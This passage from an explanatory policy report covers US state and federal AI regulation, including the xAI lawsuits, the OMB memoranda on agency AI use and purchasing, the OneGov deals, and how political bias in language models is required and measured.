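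Colorado never gave that answer in court. Weiser did not oppose the department's entry into the case, and he joined xAI in asking for a pause. According to the National Law Review, his office promised not to make rules or enforce the law until the legislative session had ended and any resulting rulemaking was complete. xAI's complaint quotes him as saying in August 2025 that the bill was "really problematic" and needed fixing.

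On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the pause. The state may not investigate or penalize any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block enforcement while the case continues. xAI must file that request within 28 days of Colorado adopting its final rules. The pause also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session, and as worded it protects every company, not just xAI. Judge Chung's order is still the latest significant ruling in the case. The only docket activity between then and mid-November was an attorney's withdrawal, and no judge has ruled on whether the law was constitutional.

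The legislature settled much of the dispute itself by replacing the law. On 14 May, Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which Davis Polk describes as decidedly narrower. It drops the duty of reasonable care and the mandatory impact assessments and risk-management programs. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a business must still tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the business must explain in plain language what role the system played, and they can ask how to correct wrong personal data. Small businesses and nonprofits must comply too.

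The lawsuit alone does not explain the repeal. Polis and Weiser had wanted changes since June 2024, and the legislature had already delayed the law. But two sessions of negotiations had failed to fix it, and a new law then passed within weeks of the federal government becoming involved.

The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's Office filed draft rules in August and revised them in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained for the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules would arrive only shortly before the replacement takes effect, and that Weiser's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" was not binding. The Chamber wants companies to have at least twelve months to prepare. They may get much of that time anyway, because Chung's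 order binds the state until after a ruling on a motion that xAI has not yet filed.

EPIC thinks the new law may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. The equal protection claim seems the most likely to become moot, because the duty to prevent discrimination no longer exists. If xAI dropped that claim, the Justice Department might need a new reason to be in the case.

### Minnesota's nudification ban

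xAI brought its next challenge against a much more popular kind of law. Minnesota banned AI tools that produce realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricts too much lawful speech. The Justice Department filed in xAI's support, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported in August.

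The judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September. According to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page on the case-tracking site AI Challenge Watch, this was mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's passage to sue. The judge also found no irreparable harm and thought the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state, but did not discuss whether the ban violates the First Amendment. xAI appealed the same day. The side the department supports has not yet won a contested ruling in either state, but it hasn't lost on the constitutional questions either.

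### The frontier-model laws

California's and New York's laws on frontier models relate more closely to the administration's stated worry about national competitiveness, since they apply directly to the companies building the most capable systems. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, days after Trump's order. Lawmakers later amended it to resemble California's law more closely, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

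Trump's order could be used against these laws in several ways. The Commerce Department must look for unconstitutional disclosure requirements, an FCC disclosure standard would compete with the states' own, and frontier safety isn't among the named exceptions. In a letter reported by S&P Global in March 2026, two members of Congress, Evans and Langworthy, added the RAISE Act to the laws under attack and called New York a "de facto national regulator". They have a point about the reach of such laws, because a developer will not write one safety framework for New York and a different one for Ohio.

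Still, frontier-model laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act are hard to challenge in court because they mostly require companies to publish and report information, and courts usually let states demand factual, uncontroversial information from businesses. The laws also have support on the right. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Neither the Colorado suit nor the Minnesota suit involves a frontier-model law, so rulings in the administration's favor in both cases could leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act unaffected.

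### The preemption bills of 2026

Congress could override these laws with a single law of its own, and the proposals of 2026 offered more in return than the moratorium had. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had helped defeat the moratorium, released a draft that combined preemption with protections for children and artists. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In exchange, states could not, for three years, make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models".

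That wording would affect frontier-model laws most. Colorado's new rules would have a good chance of surviving because they cover how businesses use AI to make decisions. Developers would gain less than it may appear, since they would swap state transparency duties for federal ones covering similar risks. Their main gain would be a single regulator and three years in which no state could add stricter rules. The outcome for states would depend on whether the federal duties are as strong as the state duties they replace, and on what happens when the three years run out.

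None of these proposals has become law. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers after winning the November elections. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections but thinks a federal standard is now more likely. Democrats can now demand more in exchange for preemption, while Trump can veto any bill he considers too burdensome.

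States have less reason to wait in the meantime. In June, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (Levy, 2026) reported that legislators had retreated from broad bills on AI bias, several of which governors had vetoed or derailed. They were returning with narrower bills on children's chatbots, employers' use of AI and catastrophic risks. On 1 December, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) announced a survey by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech industry group, that found state AI regulation expanding and interest in AI legislation among both parties.

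## What rules must an agency follow when it buys or uses AI?

The Trump administration requires federal agencies to assess AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, although it went to court against a Colorado law that required much the same of businesses. OMB set out the agencies' duties in two memoranda on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, governs how they buy it.

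Both memoranda apply to nearly every executive agency, but they don't cover AI in national security systems, such as those that control weapons or handle intelligence. M-25-21 also creates no rights for the public, so someone who loses a benefit because an agency ignored it would need another law to sue under.

### Chief AI officers and inventories

Every agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer, who can be an existing official with significant expertise in AI. The officer promotes AI within the agency, advises its head, maintains the inventory of uses and tracks the risky ones. The officer also decides when to waive the safeguards on AI, which is awkward for someone whose job is to promote it. The 24 largest agencies must also have a governance board chaired by the deputy head, and most of them must publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI. Every agency that uses AI or expects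 to must publish a compliance plan every two years until 2036.

Agencies must list their uses of AI at least once a year, send the list to OMB and post a public version. The trade publication FedScoop reports that the practice began with an executive order late in Trump's first term and that Congress later wrote it into law. Intelligence agencies are exempt, and the Pentagon doesn't have to list individual uses. According to *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies report some widely used commercial AI in consolidated form. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how much federal employees use AI.

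### High-impact AI

Most AI in government triggers no special safeguards under M-25-21. The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
- access to critical government resources or services;
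- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including classified information.

OMB presumes that fifteen kinds of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk that a foreign visitor poses, screening job applicants and deciding benefit claims. An official who concludes that one of these uses isn't high-impact must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer. A system isn't exempt just because a human makes the final decision.

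The presumption still covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, and a decision can have several principal bases. In M-25-22, OMB cites the same definition but writes "the primary basis", of which there can be only one. M-25-21 should prevail, since M-25-22 refers to it for the meaning of the term, but an agency looking for a narrow reading could point to the wording in M-25-22.

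High-impact AI triggers seven minimum practices:

1. The agency tests the system before deployment, in a way that reflects real-world results. If it can't inspect the model, it can query the service and study the answers.
2. It writes an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefits, data, costs, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. A colleague who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
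3. It monitors the system after deployment, with periodic human review where feasible.
4. It trains the staff who operate the system to interpret and act on its output.
5. It provides suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
6. It gives the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. It lets users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate, and takes that feedback into account.

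Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices. They must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

An agency can keep using a system without all seven practices in two ways. First, it can run a pilot of limited scale and duration, which the chief AI officer must certify. People should be able to opt in or out where possible. Second, the chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons.

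### Buying AI

M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts if an agency exercises an option after that date to extend them. It exempts common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. The exemption probably doesn't apply if an agency buys the word processor mainly for its AI features.

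Contracts must state what the government and the vendor each own, especially when government information is used to train or adjust a model. They must also permanently prohibit the vendor from using non-public government data, or the system's outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. A vendor can still adjust a private model for the agency's own use.

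OMB also wants to prevent "lock-in", where changing vendors becomes too expensive. Contracts must protect against this, though the protections can vary. Examples are a duty to hand over knowledge to a successor vendor, data and models in portable formats, government rights to code written under the contract, and transparent pricing.

The preference for American products is vaguer. OMB's policy is to buy American and maximize the use of AI "developed and produced in the United States", as far as the law allows. OMB sets no quota and does not explain how to classify, say, an American company's product built on a Chinese open-weight model.

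### What OMB kept from 2024, and what it dropped

The Biden administration issued two memoranda, M-24-10 on using AI and M-24-18 on buying it. Much of their content survived despite the Trump administration's talk of sweeping away Biden's AI policy, as the title of Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* suggests. OMB kept the chief AI officers, the inventories, the "principal basis" test, the waivers and most of the minimum practices. Concerns about lock-in and about vendors training on government data also date from 2024. OMB merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into a single category, "high-impact".

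Most of the cuts were to protections for individuals. Under M-24-10, agencies had to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, let them choose a human instead. Agencies also had to look for significant disparities between demographic groups and mitigate them. M-25-21 doesn't generally require notice, and it provides for an opt-out only in pilots. Agencies must still watch for unlawful discrimination, which is a narrower task than looking for disparities.

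The preference for American AI is new, and the tone is much more enthusiastic about adoption. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow progress. But agencies must still complete substantial paperwork for a high-impact system.

### An example: an LLM for benefit claims

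Suppose an agency wants to buy an LLM that reads disability claims, summarizes the medical evidence and recommends whether to pay.

Before approaching vendors, the agency assembles a team, normally including specialists in procurement, security, privacy and civil rights. The team lists possible risks and makes an initial judgment about whether the use is high-impact. Deciding benefit claims is on OMB's high-impact list, and an LLM's recommendation to pay or refuse a claim looks very much like a principal basis for the decision. If the LLM only wrote summaries, the agency could argue that it just helped a human reader. That argument is good if claims officers still read the files, but if they are too busy, the summaries effectively determine which evidence counts.

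The agency then does market research. It should see the products work in realistic conditions, which here would mean using badly scanned doctors' notes rather than a vendor's clean samples. It should also find out how hard it would be to switch products later, and consider newcomers as well as the usual contractors.

In the solicitation, which invites vendors to make offers, the agency discloses that the use is likely to be high-impact. It also lists the documentation it will need for the impact assessment and includes terms on data and vendor lock-in. Because the product is an LLM, the truth-seeking and neutrality requirements of a later memorandum, M-26-04, also apply.

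The agency must then test the competing products as far as practicable. A sensible test would use old claims with known outcomes, including refusals overturned on appeal. OMB says vendors should not have access to the data used in an agency's independent evaluations. A vendor with access could tune its model to the test claims.

The contract prohibits the vendor from training its commercial models on claimants' medical records without consent. It also gives the agency the right to test the LLM regularly, perhaps every quarter. OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to return to an earlier version if an update performs worse, and suggests asking for notice of new features. Both are optional, which seems like a mistake for LLMs. A vendor can replace the model behind a service overnight, and the agency's test results would then describe a model that nobody is using. (GSA has drafted a standard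 clause with further terms.)

Before the LLM handles real claims, the agency must give it a security authorization, finish the tests and the impact assessment, and train its claims officers. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors can struggle to tell when in a purchase to do the risk assessments. Much of the information for the assessment comes from the vendor, so an agency that first considers the assessment after signing the contract has to rely on whatever documentation the contract requires.

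Once the LLM is in use, the agency monitors its performance and adds it to the inventory. A claimant who loses must have access to human review, which the agency can provide through its existing appeals process. But M-25-21 doesn't require the agency to reveal that an LLM was involved, so a claimant could appeal without suspecting that the LLM had misread a scan.

Record-keeping rules could make such an error harder to trace. The National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using an AI platform doesn't by itself create federal records, but a summary may become a record if the agency relies on it for a decision. Agencies may destroy some of these records, called "intermediary" records, once the next record exists. If a claim summary counted as intermediary, the agency could delete it after writing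 the decision, and nobody hearing the appeal could check what the claims officer had read.

When the contract ends, the agency and the vendor arrange the return of data in a usable format. Ideally, the agency settles those terms before signing, while it can still choose another vendor.

### OneGov and USAi

Agencies can avoid part of this work by buying through OneGov, a program in which GSA negotiates prices with technology companies for the whole government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all made offers at nominal prices in August 2025, and Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI also signed agreements that year. In October 2026 GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business, a Maryland firm called (US)AI (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). The firm is unrelated to GSA's own platform, USAi.

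The three main chatbot deals have since diverged:

| Company | Introductory price | Terms as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage until 31 December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per user | 40% off usage, no minimum purchase |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Same price until 28 February 2027 |

OpenAI was the first to change its pricing. Agencies pay by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, under the deal that Will (2026) described in September in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Anthropic followed on 27 October, having returned to OneGov after federal platforms dropped it during its dispute with the Pentagon. Google kept its flat price but has extended it only for short periods. Its second extension appeared on GSA's website two days after the previous one expired, according to Will (2026) in *Google again extends GSA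 OneGov deal for Gemini*.

Paying by the token is fairer to an agency that uses little AI, but it makes budgeting harder. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites a warning from the analyst firm Gartner that vendors are not transparent about how they count and bill tokens. Forrester, another analyst firm, points out that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. A percentage discount doesn't cap the cost either, because the vendor sets the list price.

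GSA says that OneGov has saved nearly $1.7 billion, including $1.4 billion on AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 per employee. The actual savings depend on what agencies would have paid otherwise. If GSA measured against list prices, its figure includes money that many agencies would never have spent.

USAi, GSA's shared platform for trying out models from several companies, is also no longer free. Since September 2026, agencies have paid a platform fee plus the cost of their usage. In *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026), Ryan Palmer, GSA's lead architect for AI, argues that the platform spares agencies months of security approvals and stops them from solving the same problems separately. This is a reasonable case for a shared service, though agencies that joined when it was free now have to find money for it.

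Critics worry that the low prices were a way to make agencies dependent. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the prices to Microsoft's offer of "free" security upgrades after cyberattacks in the early 2020s, which left agencies locked in to its products. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) raises the possibility of "behavioral dependency," where taking a chatbot away is disruptive, even if the contract allows it, because employees have built their routines around it.

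GSA has a fair answer to part of this concern. It says it began the AI deals because agencies wanted to try new technology. It also signed with several competitors so that an agency can use more than one. *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026) reported that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages federal hiring, keeps four AI tools available and that more than 70% of its staff use LLMs. OPM could probably drop any one of the four tools, but dropping all of them would be much harder if their prices rose together.

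The introductory offers also fit poorly with M-25-22, in which OMB suggests favoring vendors who charge uniform, publicly available prices and avoid exclusive discounts that steer spending toward one vendor or group of vendors. A $1 price for government customers is far from uniform. The new agreements are somewhat better because agencies can leave and don't have to commit to a minimum spend, but they still rely on special discounts.

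### What agencies have actually done

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies in the 2025 inventory, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. Some of the increase may come from better reporting. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), a reconstruction of OMB's data, counts 445 high-impact systems, about 12% of the total. Agencies listed another 110 systems as presumed high-impact but decided they did not meet the definition.

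When the deadline for the minimum practices passed in April 2026, compliance was patchy. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked the answers against their inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the compliance entries for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies. It had retired four others or moved them back to development. NASA said its single high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.

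The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had posted no update and didn't answer FedScoop. They may have had the safeguards in place, but outsiders had no way to check. Homeland Security uses Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. A partial shutdown had limited that department's work for more than 50 days, but Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, noted that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

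Waivers have been rare. National Law Review reports that the National Archives will grant them only in "exceptional circumstances". FedScoop found one in use, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department had not classified the tool as high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

Agencies can avoid these duties more easily by deciding that a system isn't high-impact than by issuing a waiver. The Energy Department reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, around the deadline. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These decisions may well be right, since an office assistant or a filing tool is rarely a principal basis for a decision. The timing is still uncomfortable, because reclassifying a system removes all seven duties, while a waiver removes only the ones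 it lists.

AI used in hiring is harder to classify. In August 2026, OPM said that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). But OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes "pre-employment screening". The two positions are compatible only if hiring managers do not rely heavily on the AI's output, and an agency would have to watch its managers at work to know whether they do.

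Similarly, the Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses in its inventory, although lending is its main business and decisions on loans are on OMB's list. It may not use AI for those decisions. However, its inspector general concluded in September 2026 that it needed better classification of high-impact uses and an AI governance board (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). M-25-21 required it to have the board by July 2025.

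Staff shortages may limit the safeguards more than any of these definitions do. An IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after workforce cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). M-25-21 requires human oversight suited to each high-impact use, and understaffed agencies must comply unless they have a waiver.

The Pentagon has the same problem. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) examined the department's "Responsible AI" policy, which covers military systems outside OMB's rules. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. By then, the office that oversees responsible use had filled three of its ten authorized positions, according to Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

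GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten projects are too few to support an estimate for all 378. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address its staffing needs and define who is responsible for what, and suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations.

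## What does the "unbiased AI" requirement demand, and can it be checked?

Since December 2025, federal agencies have had to require truthfulness and political neutrality in new contracts for LLMs. An agency can check whether a vendor has supplied the required documents, and it can compare how a model handles left-leaning and right-leaning requests. But neither Trump nor OMB has said how neutral a model must be to pass, and the same model can look balanced on one published test and partisan on another.

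### Executive Order 14319

The requirement comes from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which Trump signed on 23 July 2025. At the signing, he said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

In the order, Trump cites three embarrassing outputs from AI models. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first two examples involve pictures, but the order's purchasing rule covers only models that generate language.

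Agencies may buy only LLMs developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires LLMs to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must put accuracy and objectivity first and admit uncertainty where reliable evidence is incomplete or conflicting. The second, ideological neutrality, requires LLMs to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", of which Trump names only diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers also must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them.

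That last exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of the requirement. A vendor could give its model a political slant and publish the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) that creates it. That seems to satisfy the rule for developers, but the model would hardly be a "nonpartisan tool". The truth-seeking requirement has no such exception, so a vendor can't excuse false answers by disclosing them.

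Trump's definition of DEI is also broad. It covers suppressing facts about race or sex, which conflicts with truth-seeking, but it also covers the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which scholars study and debate. OMB dropped the words "such as DEI" when it restated the principle for agencies.

### What OMB told agencies to do

OMB published its instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, on 11 December, three weeks after the 120-day deadline. They apply to any LLM an agency procures, however the agency plans to use or modify it.

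National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. Agencies don't have to apply the memorandum to models they get under a free open-source license, but should check them before use. It also doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own paperwork. For image and voice generators, agencies should follow the memorandum "where practicable", and this weaker standard covers the Viking pictures.

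At a minimum, agencies must ask the vendor for:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes things like training, risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency can ask for more information if the planned use calls for it, for example because the public will talk to the model. The longer list includes system prompts, content filters, the methods and results of bias tests, and changes a reseller has made to someone else's model. It also includes any training done abroad and any changes made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government, which would cover changes made for Colorado as well as for the European Union.

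OMB tells agencies that, where practicable, they should avoid demanding a model's weights (its parameters), which are a developer's most valuable secret. Agencies lose little by this, because they can find a political slant much more easily by questioning the model than by inspecting its weights.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, including a process for their own staff to report bad outputs. They should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend one. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise, while Trump's order has no expiry date.

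OMB tells agencies to label the relevant requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment. This helps an agency end a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. It also increases the legal risk of lying, because a vendor that knowingly deceives the government about something material to payment can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. Under the order, a vendor that loses its contract for failing to fix a breach must also pay for removing its model.

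In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that OMB set no minimum level of detail for the documents and lets vendors evaluate themselves. She notes that xAI's updated model card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". An agency could presumably accept that card and still meet OMB's minimum requirements.

### The Energy Department's version

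The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an acquisition letter to its contracting officers, was issued on 8 May 2026, eight weeks after OMB's deadline. It applies when AI is a "predominant function" of what the department is buying, which looks narrower than OMB's rule. For now, it excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run most of the national laboratories. The department says the policy is complicated to apply to research. This exclusion leaves a large gap, because much of the department's AI work happens in those laboratories.

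The attached contract clause is stricter than the order in one respect. Trump prohibited developers from *intentionally* encoding partisan judgments, while the Energy Department requires that a system not systematically favor or disfavor any party, ideology or viewpoint in its default behavior. A vendor whose model accidentally picked up a slant from its training data could comply with Trump's rule for developers and still breach the clause. The department's wording is easier to enforce because an agency can measure a slant without having to prove that the developer intended it, which is rarely possible.

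The vendor must test for bias, using "prompt pairs" (matching requests from opposing political sides) where feasible. It must also confirm every year that the system still complies, warn the department before material changes, and fix any material bias at its own expense. The clause sets no passing score, and its reference to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites" leaves it unclear who writes the test.

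If the department finds a material breach, it can notify the vendor in writing and set a deadline for fixing it. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluation or terminate the contract. The clause doesn't mention the cost of removing the model, although Trump's order requires contracts to make the vendor pay it.

### Three hard cases

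Suppose a federal employee asks an LLM whether past housing policy harmed Black Americans. It is well documented that the Federal Housing Administration refused to insure many mortgages in Black neighborhoods from the 1930s. Economists still disagree about how much of today's wealth gap results from this policy. A truth-seeking model should state the policy plainly and acknowledge the disagreement about its lasting effects. A neutral model should give much the same answer, without recommending or dismissing reparations.

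Many historians would call it "systemic racism", but Trump lists that concept under DEI. A sensible official would let the model explain the term and identify who uses it, because explaining an idea isn't manipulating the reader. A nervous vendor might train the model to avoid the term, which would make the answer less informative and no more neutral.

The principles conflict more sharply over climate change. The evidence that human emissions are warming the planet is overwhelming, so truth-seeking requires saying so plainly. It also requires acknowledging what is uncertain, such as how much the planet would warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled (probably 2.5 to 4 degrees Celsius, according to the UN's climate panel). But Republicans are much more likely than Democrats to doubt that humans are the cause, and the Energy Department's clause forbids default answers that disadvantage any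 "viewpoint", with no exception for wrong ones. A model that gave both sides equal weight might satisfy that clause but would fail at truth-seeking.

Putting truth-seeking ahead of neutrality can also help the right. Nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, and a truthful model should say so to a user who opposes nuclear power. The neutrality requirement is probably best read as applying to questions that evidence can't settle. Whether to tax carbon, for example, depends partly on values, so a model should set out the arguments without choosing a side. However, neither Trump nor OMB has said that truth-seeking takes priority.

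Finally, suppose an agency speechwriter asks for a fierce speech defending the president's border policy. The neutrality principle allows this because the user prompted the judgment. The truth-seeking principle covers prompts for "factual information or analysis", and a speech is arguably neither, so on a literal reading the order would allow invented statistics in it, which no agency should want. The speech alone also can't show whether the model is neutral, so someone has to request an equally fierce speech from the other side and see whether the model refuses or waters it down.

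### How researchers measure slant

The easiest way to check a model for political bias is to give it a political quiz. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots on the 62-question Political Compass Test and a 16-question quiz from Pew Research. The researchers asked each question three times in fresh chats and pressed chatbots that did not answer at first. Gemini consistently refused. The mainstream chatbots that answered mostly leaned left, and only Grok's political position had shifted noticeably since earlier testing.

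However, a model's quiz results depend on how the quiz is given. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports how eight open models scored on the Political Compass Test under 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other settings. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but the settings significantly affected their scores.

Convovo, a research studio led by a Cornell professor, forced models to choose candidates in nearly 500 midterm races. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the study used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That is a reasonable defense of ChatGPT, but it is less relevant to agencies that build their own tools on developer interfaces. A better objection is that the researchers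 told the models not to hedge, even though a neutral model should hedge when asked to choose a candidate.

Another approach is to ask the public. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford showed 10,007 Americans answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and collected 180,126 evaluations. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The Stanford Graduate School of Business specifies that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. This method is much closer to real use than a quiz, but it can't distinguish a slanted answer from a correct one that happens to favor a party, so a plain yes to a question about climate change could count as bias.

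The Washington Post adapted that study's questions in June 2026 and looked at which side's arguments each model gave. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, found that Gemini offered both left and right positions in more than 90% of its answers. By contrast, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers and 70% of those from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro contained only left-leaning arguments, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that the Post allowed only 30 words per answer. That limit leaves little room for balance, though Gemini usually presented both sides within it.

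Whether a model counts as politically neutral also depends on the country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) analyzed about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues, and found that the models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. A centrist position in Sweden, for instance on public health care, can be well to the left in the United States.

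### The developers' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". A GPT-5 model graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored as badly as 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Emotionally charged liberal prompts led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses showed signs of bias, but most of those conversations aren't about politics.

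*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) uses prompt pairs, the method that OMB and the Energy Department both mention. It covers 150 topics with 1,350 pairs, such as matching requests to defend Democratic and Republican health policy. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and well argued. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran some models with their system prompts and others, including GPT-5, without them, and acknowledges that this can affect the results.

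In October 2026, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for its newer models. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, says the site could not find how many prompt pairs or which grader Anthropic had used. In the site's own small test, a judge from outside Anthropic rated two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs.

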